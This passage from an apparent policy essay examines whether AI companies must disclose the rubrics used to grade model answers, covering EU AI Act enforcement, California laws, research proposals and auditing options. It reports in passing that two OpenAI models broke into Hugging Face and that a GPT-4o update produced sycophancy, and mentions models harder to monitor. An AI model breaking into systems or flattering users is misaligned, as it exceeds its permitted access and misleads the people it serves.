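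This interpretation seems right, but it excludes most everyday grading, such as whether ChatGPT may tell a grieving user "I know what that's like", which has little to do with systemic risk. A rubric for refusing weapons requests is much more relevant. The Code lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation, and signatories must keep a detailed description of their mitigations for the AI Office. The AI Office therefore has its strongest claim to the safety rubrics, but these are also the rubrics for which there is the best case for withholding some examples from the public.

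### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems and fine them (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Because the Commission can demand information as well as standard documents, its AI Office could probably request a rubric it needed to assess compliance.

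The AI Office has had other priorities. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

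*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents and about signs that new models are harder to monitor. None of the reported questions concerns rating criteria. This omission is understandable, because in the same year two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament. The letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations. Verifying a rubric would take time and skill, and the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

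### California and the White House

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons might describe that training as a safeguard, but it doesn't have to publish the rubric it used. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

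A second California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the types of labels used in any labelled data. Preference data arguably counts as labelled data, so a company might have to disclose that raters chose between two answers or scored them from 1 to 7, but it wouldn't have to disclose which qualities it told them to reward.

The White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026, and the companies are due to have outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors can check a company's safety procedures without reading its rubrics, so these audits will reveal how answers are graded only if their scope includes training criteria. Even then, the public would learn only what the auditors were free to report.

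### What researchers have asked for

In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues listed details that companies should disclose to the public, to auditors or to both when they use RLHF for high-stakes purposes. The items closest to rating criteria are:

- how the company selected and trained its raters
- how it chose the examples they rated
- what type of feedback they gave, such as choices or scores
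- how it checked the quality of ratings and the agreement between raters
- how it fitted the reward model, and whether it treated disagreement as noise.

Each item is meant to reveal a particular risk. Details about how raters were selected, for example, could show that they were unrepresentative or lacked the necessary skills. The list also includes test results for the reward model and the finished chatbot, and plans to correct failures.

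The list omits the raters' written instructions and the weights on different rewards. A company could complete every item and still keep its rubric private, unless an auditor insisted that a description of the raters' training must include their guidelines. This gap is surprising in a paper that calls the choice of instructions arbitrary.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposed something closer to a record of the reward itself. A Reward Report states what a system optimises for and why its designers chose that goal, and the designers update it as the system changes. For the GPT-4o update, such a report would have recorded the new signal based on users' ratings. It wouldn't necessarily have warned anyone about sycophancy, because OpenAI worked out the combined effect of its changes only afterwards.

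Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024 that companies publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. This would be the easiest of the three proposals to turn into law, because signatories of the EU Code already have to write such a document for regulators, and the main change would be making it public. But it would add little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish long behaviour policies.

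### What research papers report

Academic researchers also ask people to rate AI answers, usually to test a model rather than to train it. They have less commercial reason to hide their instructions, but they often leave them out of their papers.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 details that papers with human ratings could report. They cover what people judged, what instructions they were given, who they were, and how the researchers analysed the results. The team then read 284 papers from leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

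| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human ratings | 19% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Only five papers reported more than 13. These figures are generous, because a paper got credit for any mention of a detail, however incomplete.

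Nearly every paper named its criteria, but only about half printed the instructions that defined them. A reader may learn that people rated "coherence" without learning what they counted as coherent. AI companies do much the same when they announce that they train for helpfulness and safety. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation if researchers with little to protect also leave out the instructions, so a standard disclosure form might improve reporting with little extra work.

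Mei and colleagues argue that authors can report the essentials briefly, and they offer a paragraph about their own study as a model. In it, they report that their annotators agreed on 73% of yes/no questions, but in the paper's methods section they report 81%. The 73% may be an overall figure with the wrong label. The error is small, like the leftover score in OpenAI's 2022 instructions, and readers could catch both because the documents were public.

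### Five forms of disclosure

A company or a legislator could choose among at least five forms of disclosure, or combine them:

| Form | What someone could check | Main cost | How a false or outdated document could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Whether the criteria are reasonable and consistent, and whether the model's answers fit them | Help for attackers and rivals, and political pressure | Raters see that it differs from their instructions |
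| Publication without dangerous examples | The same, apart from the removed cases | Editing, and the risk of removing too much | An auditor compares it with the full text |
| Restricted disclosure | Whether the rubric matches the training records | Expert staff, and a public that must trust them | An auditor grades old answers again |
| Dated log of changes | Whether new behaviour followed a new criterion or weight | Constant record-keeping | Behaviour changes with no matching entry |
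| Summary statistics | How consistently graders applied the criteria | Repeat ratings and analysis | An auditor recalculates them from the raw ratings |

**Full publication** is the only form of disclosure that lets a user quote the exact rule a bad answer broke. Raters could also tell if the published criteria were fake, though an outdated version is harder to spot because it may once have been accurate. A company could therefore state which models it trained with each version and the dates when it used that version.

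**Publication with dangerous examples removed** keeps most of these benefits if readers know what is missing. SB 53's rule on redactions would work well here. If Google had stated in its shortened 2013 search guidelines how many pages it had removed and what they covered, readers wouldn't have needed a leak to learn about the cuts.

**Restricted disclosure** is the EU's approach. Its advantage is that an auditor can see training records as well as the rubric, and so can test whether raters used that rubric. Suppose a company's raters normally agree with each other on 73% of comparisons. The auditor gives new raters 400 randomly chosen past comparisons and the rubric the company submitted. If the original raters used that rubric, the new choices should match the old ones about 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. A match of only 60% would suggest that the original raters used something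 else, though poorly trained new raters could also lower the match.

A model judge is easier to check, because the auditor can run it again with the submitted rubric and compare the new scores with those on record. But if the company left out a line that affects few answers, a random sample could miss it. If the line changes one score in every 1,000, a sample of 400 has about a 33% chance of including a changed score. The auditor would do better to re-grade everything on record, or to concentrate on subjects where a company might want to hide a rule, such as its own products or a particular politician.

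Chan suggests less demanding ways for the AI Office to find problems in a behaviour policy, and they would work for rubrics too. A company that tests its model for sycophancy presumably wants less of it, so a submitted document that never mentions sycophancy may be incomplete. Advertisements and descriptions of training data can reveal other intentions. To catch outdated system prompts, the AI Office could ask companies whether the submitted text is current, or compare it with prompts that users have extracted from the chatbot.

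Keeping a company's submission confidential weakens one of the best safeguards, whistleblowing by raters. Raters could use the AI Office's whistleblower channel to report instructions that seem dangerous or illegal, but if they can't see the submission, they can't tell whether it differs from the guidelines they were given. The AI Office could check for differences itself by asking a few randomly chosen raters for their current instructions.

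**A dated log of changes** to the rubric can be useful even if the rubric stays private. Doctors and researchers could use an entry such as "12 March: increased the penalty for refusing harmless medical questions" to decide what to test, and it would give rivals almost nothing to copy. An entry such as "Improved guidance on health" would be too vague to be useful. Outsiders could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes that the log doesn't explain. An unexplained change would be a reason to question the company, but it wouldn't prove that the log was false.

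A company could make its log harder to falsify by publishing a hash of each version of the private rubric. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even a comma produces a different code. The EU's documentation form already suggests hashes for identifying models. In a later dispute, an auditor could confirm that the company had handed over the same text it had on the date in question. The hash wouldn't show that graders had used that text, so the auditor would still need to re-grade some answers.

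**Summary statistics** carry the least risk, because knowing how often raters agreed doesn't help anyone evade a safety rule. But they don't show what the raters were trying to reward, and averages can hide the cases that people care about most. If raters agree on 80% of ordinary comparisons but only 55% of political ones, and a tenth of the comparisons are political, the overall figure is 77.5%. A company could accurately publish that number while its raters were close to guessing on politics. A rule requiring statistics would therefore need to specify the categories to report.
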